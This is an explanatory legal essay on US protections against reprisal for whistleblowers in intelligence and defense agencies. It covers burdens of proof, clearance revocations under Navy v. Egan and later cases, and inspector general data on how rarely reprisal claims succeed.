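An agency accused of reprisal usually says that it would have taken the same action if the employee had never reported anything. The law has to allow some version of this defense, because otherwise an employee about to be fired for misconduct could keep the job by filing a complaint. But most people have something in their record that a hostile manager can use against them, so the outcome often depends on who has to prove what.

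The burden of proof in civil service law favors the employee, who has to show only that the disclosure was a contributing factor, for example because the manager knew of it and acted soon afterwards. The agency must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. The general contractor laws adopt this rule. Section 3234 does not state a burden of proof, but its instruction to follow civil service procedures "to the fullest extent possible" suggests the same one. That qualification leaves an agency some room to argue for a rule less favorable to the employee.

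In clearance cases the disclosure again needs to be only a contributing factor, but the agency can defend itself more easily. It need only prove its defense by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the defense is more likely than not to be true, and whoever decides the case must give "the utmost deference" to the agency's assessment of the threat to national security.

In military cases the agency does not have to prove the defense at all. The Congressional Research Service describes four questions for the investigator:

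1. Did the service member make or prepare a protected communication, or did a superior believe so?
2. Did someone take or threaten an unfavorable action, or withhold or threaten to withhold a favorable one?
3. Did the person responsible know or suspect that the member had communicated?
4. Would that person have done the same without knowing?

The investigator upholds the claim only if the evidence makes it more likely than not that the first three answers are yes and the last is no. If the evidence on the last question is evenly balanced, the service member loses, whereas a civil servant with the same evidence would win because the agency would have failed to prove its defense.

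### Hard cases

If an NSA engineer tells a colleague that a program is breaking the law and a manager punishes her for it, Section 3234 protects her only if the colleague is a listed recipient. A civil servant outside the intelligence agencies would generally have protection, because the civil service law does not limit who may hear an unclassified disclosure. The engineer can gain protection by also telling her supervisor. An oral report is enough, though a written one is easier to prove.

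An analyst who objects to a lawful policy is in a weaker position. DeVine states that the protections do not cover policy disputes, management disagreements or personal grievances. Unlike the definition of an urgent concern, Section 3234 does not expressly exclude policy disagreements, but the disclosure still has to be about one of the listed subjects. Civil service law protects a complaint about a lawful policy decision only if the employee reasonably believes it is evidence of listed wrongdoing. Under that approach, saying "this program is a mistake" would not qualify, but saying "this program will probably injure people, and here are the test results" might, even if a senior official had approved the program.

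The intelligence act of December 2025 requires annual training on how to report biased or politicized intelligence analysis, and it refers to an "Analytic Ombudsman" who receives such complaints. Section 3234 does not list the ombudsman as a recipient of protected disclosures. Unless the Director or an agency head has designated the ombudsman to receive them, an analyst who follows the training may also need to tell a supervisor or inspector general to be protected.

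Section 3234 does not protect a report to the press, even if the report is true and the wrongdoing serious, because journalists are not among the recipients it lists. If someone tells both a reporter and an inspector general, only the disclosure to the inspector general is protected, and the agency can argue that it acted against the person because of the leak.

A mistaken report can still be protected if the belief behind it was reasonable. If an accountant reasonably concludes from the records she can see that money is missing, she keeps her protection even when a secret account turns out to explain it. This matters in classified work, where employees often can't see the innocent explanation because of the need-to-know rule. The 2010 law on complaints to the Intelligence Community Inspector General goes further, forbidding reprisal unless the person knew that the complaint was false or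 willfully disregarded whether it was true. An honest but careless complaint to that office may therefore have protection that the same complaint to a supervisor would lack.

The military statute covers reports still in preparation, but section 3234 refers only to a disclosure "by the employee". An intelligence officer therefore has a weaker claim if her manager finds a draft complaint and retaliates before she sends it.

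The table sets out the main rules. It leaves out FBI employees, who have a separate law.

| Worker | Forbidden acts | Who decides | Is a court open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servant outside the intelligence agencies | Job reprisals and threats | Merit Systems Protection Board | Yes, on appeal |
| Employee of an agency covered by section 3234 | Job reprisals and threats | Agency head, after the inspector general's review | No |
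| Employee of a contractor to such an agency | Job reprisals and threats by the company or the agency | Agency head, after the inspector general's review | No |
| Employee of a contractor outside intelligence work | Dismissal, demotion or other discrimination | Agency head, who can issue orders to the company | Yes, with a jury if either side asks |
| Service member | Job reprisals, threats and restriction | Secretary of the service | Yes, to review the final decision |
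| Any civilian or contractor employee with a clearance | Clearance reprisals and threats | Agency head, with an appeal to the Director of National Intelligence | No |

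## Security clearances and Department of the Navy v. Egan

A manager who wants to get rid of a whistleblower in classified work may be able to do so through the person's security clearance. Once the agency revokes the clearance, it can dismiss the person for lacking one, without having to prove misconduct.

The rules on clearances make it fairly easy to retaliate against a whistleblower. Executive Order 12968, which has governed access to classified information since 1995, requires officials to resolve "any doubt" about a person in favor of national security. Officials assess qualities such as reliability, discretion and sound judgment, and a hostile manager can present a whistleblower's conduct as a lapse in any of them. For instance, someone who copies a file for an inspector general might be accused of mishandling it. An agency can also suspend access before it investigates. If some of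 its reasons are classified, the employee may have to respond without seeing all of them.

Courts will rarely examine an agency's reasons for denying or revoking a security clearance. The rule comes from Department of the Navy v. Egan, a Supreme Court case about a laborer with a criminal record who was not a whistleblower.

### Thomas Egan's dismissal

Thomas Egan started work in November 1981 at a naval base in Bremerton, Washington, that serviced nuclear-armed Trident submarines. Every job there was sensitive, so he could keep his only if he passed a security check. While he waited for the result, he had limited duties and could not board a submarine.

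In February 1983 the Navy told Egan it intended to deny him a clearance. It cited convictions for assault and for being a felon in possession of a gun, two earlier firearm convictions that he had left off his application, and his statements about past drinking. Egan replied that he had paid his debt to society, that he had not read the form as asking about convictions more than seven years old, and that alcohol had not been a problem for three years. He also sent favorable material from his supervisors. The Navy denied the clearance. The base had no nonsensitive job for him, and he lost his post that July, while his appeal inside the Navy was still pending.

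Egan challenged his removal before the Merit Systems Protection Board. The official who first heard the case ruled for him because the Navy had not listed its criteria or shown that it had weighed the evidence. The full board reversed that ruling, finding that it had no authority to judge the merits of a clearance decision. A divided appeals court then ruled that the board had that authority.

In February 1988 the Supreme Court ruled for the Navy, five votes to three. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, Justice Blackmun (1988) wrote that the board could check whether the Navy had denied the clearance, whether the job required one, whether the Navy had followed the proper procedures and whether a transfer to nonsensitive work was feasible. It could not review whether the denial was justified.

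### The majority's premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. The Constitution makes the President Commander in Chief, and his authority to control access to national security information comes mainly from that role. It exists even where Congress has not granted it.
2. Nobody has a right to a clearance. Officials may grant one only when this is "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security".
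3. A clearance decision is a prediction about whether a person might compromise secrets, and it may rest on things the person cannot help, such as having close relatives in a hostile country.
4. An outside body without expertise cannot reasonably review such a prediction or decide how much risk is acceptable.
5. The civil service statute lets the board review removals, long suspensions and a few other actions. It does not list the denial of a clearance.
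6. The board upholds an agency's action if a preponderance of the evidence supports it. Applying that test to clearances would put the burden on the government, whereas the clearance standard errs on the side of denial.

Blackmun concluded that Congress had not given the board this power. But he qualified this by writing that courts have been reluctant to intrude on the executive in military and national security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

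The third and fourth premises fit Egan's case well, because the dispute was about how much his past revealed about his future conduct. They fit a reprisal case less well, because the dispute there is about why an official acted in the past, which tribunals routinely decide. Nobody in *Egan* alleged a bad motive, so the majority did not have to consider this difference.

### The dissent

Justice White, joined by Justices Brennan and Marshall, argued that the majority had rewritten the civil service laws "in the name of national security". Congress had already created a special procedure for security dismissals, which gives the employee a hearing inside the agency but no appeal to the board. The Navy had chosen the ordinary procedure, which leads to a hearing before the board. After the ruling, an agency that used the ordinary procedure did not have to hold a hearing on the merits at all. White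 warned that employees could no longer demand a hearing to argue that the agency had relied on false allegations.

He also doubted that secrecy required this result. Egan's case did not seem to involve sensitive information. If a case did, the board could inspect classified documents privately, as courts did. Courts had already decided several clearance cases without documented harm to national security.

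The majority answered that the special procedure was harsher, since Egan could have lost his pay during the process and would have had no review outside the agency. The Navy had also told him its reasons, let him inspect the evidence and given him a chance to reply. That answer was fair in Egan's case, but it is less reassuring for a whistleblower, who may have to reply to the agency they have accused.

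### Statute or Constitution

Lawyers still disagree about whether the Court in *Egan* only interpreted the civil service statute or recognized a constitutional power that belongs to the President alone. If it only interpreted the statute, Congress can change the result, and employees can still bring claims under the Constitution. If it recognized an exclusive presidential power, neither is certain.

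Louis Fisher, a separation of powers specialist who advised the House Intelligence Committee in 1998, makes the fullest argument for the statutory reading. His *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (2009) draws on the briefs, the oral argument and Blackmun's papers. The Court had asked the parties whether the board was "authorized by statute" to review the merits. The Justice Department's brief called the issue "one of statutory construction", and Blackmun's private summary of the ruling described it in the same terms. At oral argument, Egan's lawyer complained that the government was building a "cloud" of national security around the law until "we can't see the statute anymore".

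Fisher reads the passages on the Commander in Chief narrowly. He argues that a power that exists without a grant from Congress lets the President act where there is no statute, but not against one. The government's 1987 brief was compatible with this reading. It said that courts had held back "absent an unambiguous grant of jurisdiction by Congress", which implies that Congress could grant it. By 2003 a Justice Department official was citing *Egan* to a Senate committee as support for the President's "exclusive power" over clearances.

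Fisher is persuasive about what the Court decided. But the constitutional passages did affect the outcome, because Blackmun relied on them to reject the usual presumption that people can appeal official decisions. Later judges who built on the constitutional side of the case therefore had a basis for it in the opinion. By Fisher's count, more than 180 reported decisions had referred to *Egan* by 2009, some on statutory grounds and others on constitutional ones.

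### How courts have extended the ruling

*Egan* concerned an administrative board's power to review clearance decisions, but courts soon applied it to their own review as well, extending it to claims under discrimination laws and then whistleblower law. In 2000 the appeals court that hears cases from the Merit Systems Protection Board held that the Whistleblower Protection Act does not authorize review of clearance decisions.

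The Fourth Circuit reached the same conclusion in the case of Walton Campbell, a scientist at an Army mapping laboratory. This federal appeals court covers Virginia and Maryland, where many intelligence agencies have their headquarters. After two coworkers complained about his behavior, Campbell sent his managers an email headed "Whistleblowing on aberrant staff behavior", which questioned the coworkers' fitness to hold clearances. A manager looked into his allegations and found no merit in them. Days later, police arrested him at work for stalking and found that he was wearing a hidden microphone. The Army suspended his clearance and then suspended him from his job. A jury acquitted him of stalking, and the Defense Department's hearings office restored his clearance in September 2007, about two and a half years after he had lost it.

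Campbell sued for discrimination and whistleblower reprisal. He argued that the Army should have moved him to unclassified work, as it had done with other employees who lost access. Judge King (2020), in *Campbell v. McCarthy*, ruled that the court could hear none of his claims. The Army had refused the transfer for the same reasons that it had suspended the clearance, so a judge could not examine one decision without examining the other. King also found no "unmistakable expression of purpose" by Congress to allow review. The Whistleblower Protection Act lists twelve kinds of personnel action, and the closest to a clearance decision is a catch-all phrase about significant changes in duties or working conditions, which he considered too vague.

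Campbell was not a typical whistleblower, but the same rule applies to people with stronger cases. A civilian engineer at the Defense Department can normally take a reprisal claim to the Merit Systems Protection Board and then to court. If the department suspends her clearance instead of demoting her, she loses most of that recourse.

The rule can also shield private companies. In *United States ex rel. Johnson v. Raytheon* (2024), the Fifth Circuit applied *Egan* to a former employee's retaliation claims against a defense contractor, because judging them would have meant reviewing the Navy's decision about his access to secrets. A dissenting judge objected that this risked giving contractors immunity. A company could report a troublesome employee to the government as a security risk, wait for the government to remove his access, and then cite that decision as its reason for firing him. The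 right to a jury trial that Congress gave most defense contractors' employees would then offer him little protection.

### Constitutional claims and the Lee decision

For decades it was unclear whether *Egan* also barred constitutional claims. Later in 1988, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring such claims, even though the Director had broad statutory power to fire him. The Court said that leaving constitutional claims without any court to hear them would raise a "serious constitutional question".

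After the FBI revoked his clearance and fired him, Jason Lee, an American of Chinese ancestry, challenged the revocation, claiming that it was based on his race, national origin and protected speech. He had failed polygraph examinations in 2013 and 2014. Before a third in 2018, he admitted that he had been a source for press articles about what he saw as improper polygraph practices at the bureau. The examination ended when he refused to answer more questions about what he had told the press.

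The D.C. Circuit, which hears many cases against federal agencies, dismissed all of his claims. In *Lee v. Garland*, Judge Katsas (2024) treated clearance decisions as a "political question", one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches, because the Constitution commits these decisions to the President and judges have no workable standard for assessing them. To test a claim of discrimination or retaliation, a court would have to ask what motivated the decision and whether the government's reasons were good enough, and Katsas believed *Egan* forbids that review. He distinguished *Webster* as a case about a statutory power to fire people, not the President's own power to protect secrets.

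Under *Lee*, courts cannot hear an employee's claim that an agency revoked a clearance because of race, even though the Constitution forbids racial discrimination. But Katsas tied his conclusion to situations in which Congress "has not restricted" the President's use of this power, so the decision does not settle what would happen if Congress clearly restricted it.

In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit went further in one respect. Judge Sykes (2026) ruled in *Shiba v. Mullin* that a delay amounting to a denial gets the same protection from judicial review as a formal denial. An agency can therefore keep someone out of a job without ever deciding on the clearance. Dored Shiba had a provisional job offer from the US immigration service, which withdrew it after his background check stalled for more than a year. He said the delay was retaliation for earlier complaints of disability discrimination.

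Sykes also held that *Egan* requires judges to treat the executive's decision as final but does not take away a court's jurisdiction. Several other courts had assumed that it did. She saw no practical difference when the government raises *Egan* as a defense, but her wording suggests that the government could lose the defense by failing to raise it.

### Claims that courts will still hear

Courts still hear some challenges despite the rule, mostly by distinguishing a clearance decision from the steps that lead up to it. In *National Federation of Federal Employees v. Greenberg* (1993), the D.C. Circuit considered whether the government could require employees to answer questions about drug use and mental health on a security form. The employees lost, but the court heard their challenge because they objected to how the government gathered information rather than to its judgment about any one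 person.

*Rattigan v. Holder* (2012) is more useful to whistleblowers. An FBI employee of Jamaican descent said that colleagues had reported baseless security concerns about him because he had complained of discrimination. The bureau's security staff investigated and let him keep his clearance. The D.C. Circuit held that *Egan* protects the decisions of trained security officials, but not a report that another employee makes knowing it is false.

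This exception covers a common form of reprisal, in which a manager's accusation starts a security investigation. But the employee has to prove that the manager knew the accusation was false, so the exception does not cover a manager who reports a true but trivial lapse out of spite. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, dissented because he thought the exception could not be reconciled with *Egan*. Sykes also doubted it but did not need to decide, because Shiba's lawsuit challenged the loss of a job offer, not the original accusation. The exception may not last, since Kavanaugh now sits on the Supreme Court.

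A company's own security decisions may also fall outside the rule. Battelle Energy Alliance, which runs the Idaho National Laboratory for the Energy Department, revoked a guard's fitness-for-duty certification and fired him. A jury found that the company had broken disability law, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in *Gonzales v. Battelle Energy Alliance, LLC* (Christen, 2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, the court distinguished the certification from a true security clearance. A contractor's employee therefore has a better chance in court if the company acted on its own authority and no agency acted on the clearance.

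### Clearances revoked by presidential order

In 2025 President Trump began revoking clearances directly, without the usual review by security staff. Those affected included Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented the intelligence employee behind the 2019 Ukraine complaint. In a March memorandum, Trump declared that access to classified information for Zaid and others was "no longer in the national interest", and the agencies ended Zaid's access. He could no longer see even a whistleblower complaint he had helped a client file.

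That December a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the revocation. *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025) accepts that courts cannot review an individual judgment about whom to trust with secrets, but finds that no one had made such a judgment about Zaid. The government admitted that the agencies had skipped their normal process, and the memorandum did not mention national security. The judge found that the "sole reason" for the revocation was Zaid's work for whistleblowers and other clients opposed to the government. He concluded that Zaid would probably succeed in showing that the revocation violated his rights to free speech, due process and counsel.

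Judges in the same district had already ruled for four law firms whose lawyers faced similar orders. In WilmerHale's case, the court at first cited *Lee* as a reason to deny emergency relief on clearances, according to *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II*, a Stanford Law Review symposium article. It later ruled for the firm on clearances too.

These rulings matter to whistleblowers because a person with classified evidence may need a lawyer who is allowed to see it. They do less for employees who lose their own clearances. An ordinary revocation follows some individual review, which Zaid never had. Zaid's due process claim also relied on public attacks on his reputation, and the judge accepted that losing a clearance does not by itself prove reputational harm. A President who openly punishes someone without any process may therefore have to defend the decision in court, while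 an agency with the same motive can avoid this by following its usual procedures.

The government said in January 2026 that it would restore Zaid's clearance while it appealed, but left open the possibility of revoking it again for new reasons (Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*). It argued on appeal that courts may not second-guess the executive on access to secrets (Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored* (2026)). At the May 14 hearing, its lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that courts could not review a revocation made for any reason, including race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe (Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*). Anyone who wants to rely on the Zaid ruling should check whether the appeals court has since decided the case.

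More lawsuits may follow. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said in August 2026 that he would sue to get his clearance back, according to Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration to restore his security clearance* (2026).

### What section 3341(j) forbids

Section 3341(j), the statutory ban on clearance reprisals, forbids officials to take, withhold or threaten action on someone's clearance or access because of a protected disclosure. Congress left its enforcement to the executive branch. An employee with a claim can proceed as follows:

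1. They appeal within their own agency, normally within 90 days of receiving notice of the decision.
2. The agency applies the test for clearance cases described earlier, which means that it defers to its own assessment of the security threat.
3. If it finds reprisal, it must put the employee back, as nearly as is practicable and reasonable, in the position they would otherwise have held. It may also pay compensatory damages of up to $300,000.
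4. If it rejects the claim, the employee has 60 days to appeal to the Director of National Intelligence.

After that, the only possible further step is a request to an External Review Panel. The section does not permit judicial review or a private lawsuit over the merits of a clearance decision.

An employee also cannot appeal a suspension that the agency imposes while it investigates, if the suspension lasts no more than a year. The agency head can extend that period by certifying that a longer suspension is necessary to prevent imminent harm to national security. A person without access may be unable to work during that time, and many would look for another job before they could file an appeal.

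The final appeal also depends on who is Director. Tulsi Gabbard, who was Director when Zaid lost his clearance, announced the revocation on social media and later agreed in an interview that such revocations had been "fun". The section was not written for private lawyers like Zaid, but an intelligence employee with a reprisal claim at that time would have had to make the final appeal to her.

Congress chose this arrangement deliberately. In 2012 a Senate committee recognized a "critical need" to protect whistleblowers from losing their clearances. According to King, Congress appears to have considered review by the Merit Systems Protection Board and the courts, but the committee decided that a process inside the executive branch could be adequate. The whistleblower law passed that year had no provision on clearances, and the intelligence act of 2014 adopted the internal process.

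Katsas wrote in *Lee* that Congress had not attempted to restrict clearance decisions or make courts review them. He was right about review, but section 3341(j) does restrict the decisions by prohibiting those made in reprisal for a protected disclosure. A whistleblower could argue that this prohibition gives judges the workable standard that Katsas found missing. The government would answer that the same section disclaims judicial review, and the government would probably win on the current text.

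### Whether Congress should let courts decide

The best argument for judicial review is that a ban on reprisal means little if the accused agency decides whether it broke the ban. A court could decide only whether an official acted because of a protected disclosure and, if so, order a new decision by people who had no part in the first one. The agency would still predict whether the employee can be trusted with a clearance. Judges already handle classified evidence in criminal and freedom of information cases, and White noted that the Merit Systems Protection Board routinely assesses loyalty, trustworthiness and judgment. As the government's answer about the $1 million bribe shows, if no court may examine motive, the law cannot stop even a corrupt revocation unless someone inside the executive branch objects.

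The executive's case begins with the harm that mistakes can do. If officials wrongly deny a clearance, one person loses a job, but if they wrongly grant one, they can expose an entire operation or get a source killed. They therefore act on suspicions they could not prove, and a court that demanded proof would push them toward clearing people they suspect. A lawsuit might also reveal how an agency detects spies, or warn a suspect that it is watching. If supervisors could be questioned in court about their motives, some would keep quiet about a colleague who worried them. An employee who expected to lose a clearance might also make a disclosure first, so that any later action looked like reprisal.

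The government also argues that the motive for a clearance decision is hard to separate from its merits. An agency accused of reprisal will say that it acted on a security concern. To find that this was a pretext, a judge usually has to conclude that the concern was too weak to explain the decision, which requires weighing the security risk. Katsas and Sykes both relied on this point. The problem is serious when the evidence of motive is circumstantial, but much less so when a manager has written down the real reason or, as in *Rattigan*, when an accuser allegedly knew that the accusation was false.

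Congress could take account of both sides with a narrow statute that allows courts to review only reprisal claims, in closed session, after the internal appeal, and with strong deference on the security risk itself. Section 3341(j) already requires agencies to decide whether a disclosure contributed to a clearance decision, so Congress thinks someone can answer that question. Given how King read the Whistleblower Protection Act, the new law would have to mention clearances and courts expressly. In a separate opinion in the same case, Judge Richardson doubted that legislative history could ever provide a clear enough instruction.

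Even a clear statute might not guarantee review. Blackmun's qualification suggests that Congress can provide for it, and the Constitution gives Congress extensive powers over the armed forces and national defense. But the Justice Department has described the President's power over clearances as exclusive, and *Lee* calls it a "core" power. The government would probably challenge the law as unconstitutional, and the first whistleblower to use it could spend years in court before a judge considered why they lost their clearance.

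## How reprisal claims are decided and how often they succeed

Courts will not hear most reprisal claims from intelligence employees. Inspectors general investigate these claims instead, and agency heads decide whether to provide a remedy. The published figures suggest that few claims succeed. From 2010 through 2016, inspectors general at six intelligence agencies received 190 claims and upheld one. But they investigated only about a third of them, so the count does not show how many of these people had suffered reprisal.

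### From filing to a decision

Suppose an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency tells her supervisor that a contract is wasting money. Two months later she gets a poor performance review and loses a promotion. She can file a reprisal claim with her agency's inspector general or with the Defense Department's. If she files with her agency's inspector general, that office must notify the department's inspector general, who can take over the case or send it back and oversee the investigation.

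The Government Accountability Office's *Whistleblower Protection* (2017) found that the department's inspector general and the intelligence agencies' offices had not fully met the requirements for this oversight and had no process for doing so. In July 2019, they signed an agreement to clarify their roles.

The Defense Department's inspector general begins with an intake review, which asks whether the complaint describes something that could be reprisal. Staff interview the complainant and generally look for four things:

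- The complainant made a protected disclosure.
- The harmful action came after it.
- The people responsible could reasonably have known about the disclosure.
- The alleged facts support an inference of reprisal.

The office aims to finish this review in 30 days and dismisses complaints that fail it. It also declines many complaints without an intake review, often because another office normally handles them.

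If the analyst's claim passes, investigators collect records and question witnesses. The office aims to finish within 240 days for civilian employees, and the legal limit for contractors outside intelligence work is 180 days. The office missed these targets in about 83 percent of the investigations it closed in fiscal years 2013 to 2015 (October 2012 to September 2015).

The table shows who can stop the analyst's claim at each stage and who can give her a remedy.

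| Stage | Who can stop the claim | Who can order a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The inspector general's office, by declining or dismissing it | Nobody |
| Investigation | The inspector general, by finding no reprisal | Nobody, because the inspector general only recommends |
| Agency decision | The agency head, by rejecting the recommendation | The agency head |
| Request for external review | The Intelligence Community Inspector General, by refusing to convene a panel | Nobody |
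| External Review Panel | The panel, by leaving the original decision in place, or the agency head, by rejecting the panel's recommendation | The agency head |

The head of the agency that allegedly carried out the reprisal therefore has the final say on a remedy, both before and after the external review. In clearance cases, the employee can also appeal to the Director of National Intelligence.

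### Claims that never get a decision

An employee can request an External Review Panel only after completing the agency's own process. If the agency's inspector general never finishes the investigation, the employee has no decision to appeal.

A CIA officer who sued the agency under the alias James Pars filed a reprisal claim in April 2015 and still had no decision about 630 days later, when his lawsuit reached the court in December 2016. According to The Daily Beast's *US Intelligence Shut Downs Damning Report on Whistleblower Retaliation*, he was deputy chief of a CIA base in Afghanistan and complained that his boss led staff on needless errands through areas under rocket fire. He alleged that she then gave him a critical performance review and that the CIA sent him home early, which cut his pay.

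Pars's lawyer said they only wanted the CIA to complete its investigation. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case because Presidential Policy Directive 19 creates no right that a court can enforce. Most employees of defense contractors could sue after such a long delay, but Pars could not.

### External Review Panels

An External Review Panel consists of three inspectors general. The Intelligence Community Inspector General normally chairs it, and the inspector general who first reviewed the claim cannot be a member. The chair decides whether to convene a panel.

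IC OIG says the panel decides whether the original decision was a "clear error" that might warrant a different result. In ordinary legal usage, a reviewer finds clear error only when firmly convinced that the decision was a mistake. The directive does not contain this test. Under the directive, the panel decides only whether the employee suffered a prohibited action. Under the stricter test, the analyst could lose a close case even if every panel member would have ruled for her if they had decided it first.

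If the panel finds reprisal, it sends a recommendation to the agency head. Under the directive, the agency head has 90 days to tell the panel and the Director of National Intelligence what action they took. If the agency head does not reply, the Director must notify the President. A reply refusing the recommendation still meets the requirement to respond.

Between October 2025 and March 2026 the office received five new requests for panels, closed three and had 28 under evaluation. It did not report how the three closed requests ended. One panel was open but did not yet have its members. At three closures every six months, the office would need more than four and a half years to close 28 requests, even if no more arrived. The pace may improve because the office handed the program to its lawyers to speed up decisions.

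### The halted review of 190 claims

The one-in-190 figure comes from a review that the Intelligence Community Inspector General's office began in the fall of 2016. It covered the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, the NSA, the National Reconnaissance Office, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Six inspectors interviewed staff, collected investigation manuals and counted the reprisal claims that each agency's inspector general had received since 2010. Three of the six were on loan from other agencies and did not take part in interviews at their home agencies.

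The agencies' inspectors general had investigated 61 of the 190 claims. They rejected 57 and upheld one, a Defense Intelligence Agency case that took 742 days. The other three have no published result and may have been among the cases still open, one of which dated from 2010.

About 0.5 percent of the claims filed (one in 190) succeeded, as did about 1.6 percent of those investigated (one in 61). In an opinion piece for Whistleblower Network News, the whistleblower advocate Colapinto put the success rate at "about 0.05%", which is a tenth of the correct rate for claims filed.

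The share of claims investigated varied widely by agency. The NSA investigated 12 of 56 claims and the CIA 13 of 62, about one in five each. The CIA sent another 21 to other offices, mainly the one that handles discrimination complaints. The Defense Intelligence Agency investigated 19 of 50. By subtraction from the totals, the other three agencies investigated 17 of their 22 claims.

The inspectors never finished their report. In April 2017 Wayne Stone, the acting head of the office, learned that one of them was Pars, who had sued the CIA over reprisal without telling his superiors. Stone removed him and halted the review the next day. The official explanation was that Pars's involvement had tainted the review. Some former officials thought Stone used this as a pretext to suppress embarrassing findings.

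Pars had an obvious conflict of interest, and removing him was reasonable, but it is less clear why Stone had to discard the whole review. Rob Johnson, the office's former deputy head, said a single inspector could hardly contaminate a report that relied on verifiable numbers. That argument is stronger for the review's counts than for its judgments. For example, one memorandum says a complainant has a "minimal chance" of a timely and complete decision, and a source told The Daily Beast that Pars wrote it.

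The inspectors had also faced pressure to reach a favorable conclusion. At a planning meeting in September 2016, the office's general counsel, Jeanette McMillian, urged them to finish by Inauguration Day and find that the directive was working. She thought this would help the directive survive under a new President and be a "feather in the cap" for the departing Director, James Clapper.

The counts are poor evidence of how the directive affected reprisal claims, because some of the 190 claims predate the directive, which was issued in October 2012. The published figures do not separate claims from before and after the directive, so they cannot be used to test one of the review's draft conclusions, that the directive had made no difference.

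### Defense Department civilians and contractors

GAO's 2017 study is more reliable because GAO had full access to the department's case records and published its methods. GAO analyzed every civilian and contractor reprisal case that the department's inspector general closed in fiscal years 2013 to 2015. It also read 178 case files from fiscal year 2015, including every full investigation, and interviewed all 24 investigators.

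The office closed 1,197 cases in those three years. It investigated 103 of them and upheld 12, or about 12 percent of those investigated and 1 percent of those closed. It upheld the claim in one of the 29 investigations it closed in the first year and in 11 of the 74 it closed in the next two.

| Group | Complaints received | Investigations closed | Upheld | Share of investigations upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
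| Civil servants | 666 | 27 | 6 | 22% |
| Staff of base stores and similar services | 123 | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| Employees of contractors and grant recipients | 376 | 26 | 1 | 4% |
| Defense intelligence staff, and others with clearance claims | 43 | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,208 | 103 | 12 | 12% |

The figures for complaints and investigations do not cover exactly the same cases, because the office closed some cases that began before this period and left others open at the end.

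The rate for civil servants is high partly because the office keeps their cases of special interest, such as complaints against senior officials, and usually sends the rest to the Office of Special Counsel. Many of the complaints it declined could still succeed elsewhere, so the 1 percent figure understates how often Defense Department civil servants win. In fiscal year 2015, the Special Counsel closed 546 cases from the department's civil servants and investigated 53.

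The last group in the table is the most relevant to classified work, but six investigations are too few to support a conclusion. If each claim had a 12 percent chance of success, the rate for the department's investigations overall, the office would still uphold none of the six almost half the time.

The department's investigations were also slow, though the average time fell from 505 days in fiscal year 2013 to 406 in fiscal year 2015. Three of the six cases in the intelligence and clearance group met the 240-day target.

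### The 2020 study of intelligence inspectors general

GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2020) examined the same six intelligence agencies as the halted review but did not repeat that review's count of successful claims. The agencies' inspectors general received 5,794 complaints in fiscal years 2017 and 2018 and opened 960 investigations, or about one for every six complaints. These figures cover complaints of all kinds, including fraud and misconduct, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate for reprisal claims.

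The study does show how long investigations took, with each office averaging between 113 and 410 days for closed cases. But those averages leave out the slowest cases. The 87 investigations still open when the auditors checked in August 2019 had already lasted an average of 589 days.

The report also covers a selection of reprisal files. Three of the six offices, at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office, did not consistently record that they had notified complainants about their cases. They may have notified people without recording it, but an employee who was not notified might not know that she had lost and could now request an External Review Panel.

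### Results since 2025

IC OIG closed six of its own reprisal investigations between October 2025 and March 2026. It rejected five and partly upheld the sixth. In that case, an employee of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence alleged that, because of a protected disclosure, managers had not paid them for some work and had twice refused them a promotion. The inspector general sent the case to that office's chief operating officer with one recommendation, but did not publish the recommendation or say which allegation it had upheld.

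Two of the rejected claims came from CIA employees who said they faced reprisal for disclosures that included urgent-concern complaints. In another, a contractor's employee alleged that two officials had cut off computer access and recommended that the company end the employee's contract. Four of the six case numbers begin with 23, which suggests that those cases opened in 2023 and took more than two years.

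DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) has the latest detailed figures for the Defense Department, covering April to September 2025. The department's inspector general closed nine reprisal investigations, including cases brought by service members, and upheld the complaint in one. It also closed four investigations into whether officers had tried to stop service members from contacting Congress or an inspector general, and upheld the allegations in two. In one of these, a Navy captain had ordered an officer not to communicate with "other entities" without making an exception for Congress or inspectors general.

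For the following six months, DoW OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) gives a combined total of 15 investigations into reprisal, restriction and misconduct by senior officials. The comparable total for the previous six months was 16, so the office closed cases at about the same pace.

The public now waits longer for such figures. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* found that inspector general reports for April to September 2025 took an average of 106 days to appear, compared with 53 days from 2020 to 2024. A 43-day government shutdown probably contributed to the delay.

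The next table lists the rates for reprisal claims. The first two rows cover several years, while each of the last two covers only six months and a few cases.

| Claims | Filed or closed | Investigated | Upheld | Share of investigated claims upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six intelligence agencies, 2010–2016 | 190 filed | 61 | 1 | 1.6% |
| Defense Department civilians and contractors, fiscal years 2013–2015 | 1,197 closed | 103 | 12 | 12% |
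| Defense Department, April–September 2025 | Not published | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Intelligence Community Inspector General, October 2025–March 2026 | Not published | 6 | 1, in part | 17% |

### What a low success rate can show

Many claims may be weak, so a low success rate does not by itself show that investigators are unfair. Employees who have reported wrongdoing have good reason to suspect that a bad review is reprisal, but they usually cannot see why the manager wrote it. Other employees complain about events that preceded their disclosure, or about personal grievances that the law does not cover. Weak claims probably explain much of the gap between claims filed and claims investigated. They are a less convincing explanation of why claims fail after the Defense Department's intake review, which removes complaints whose facts do not suggest reprisal.

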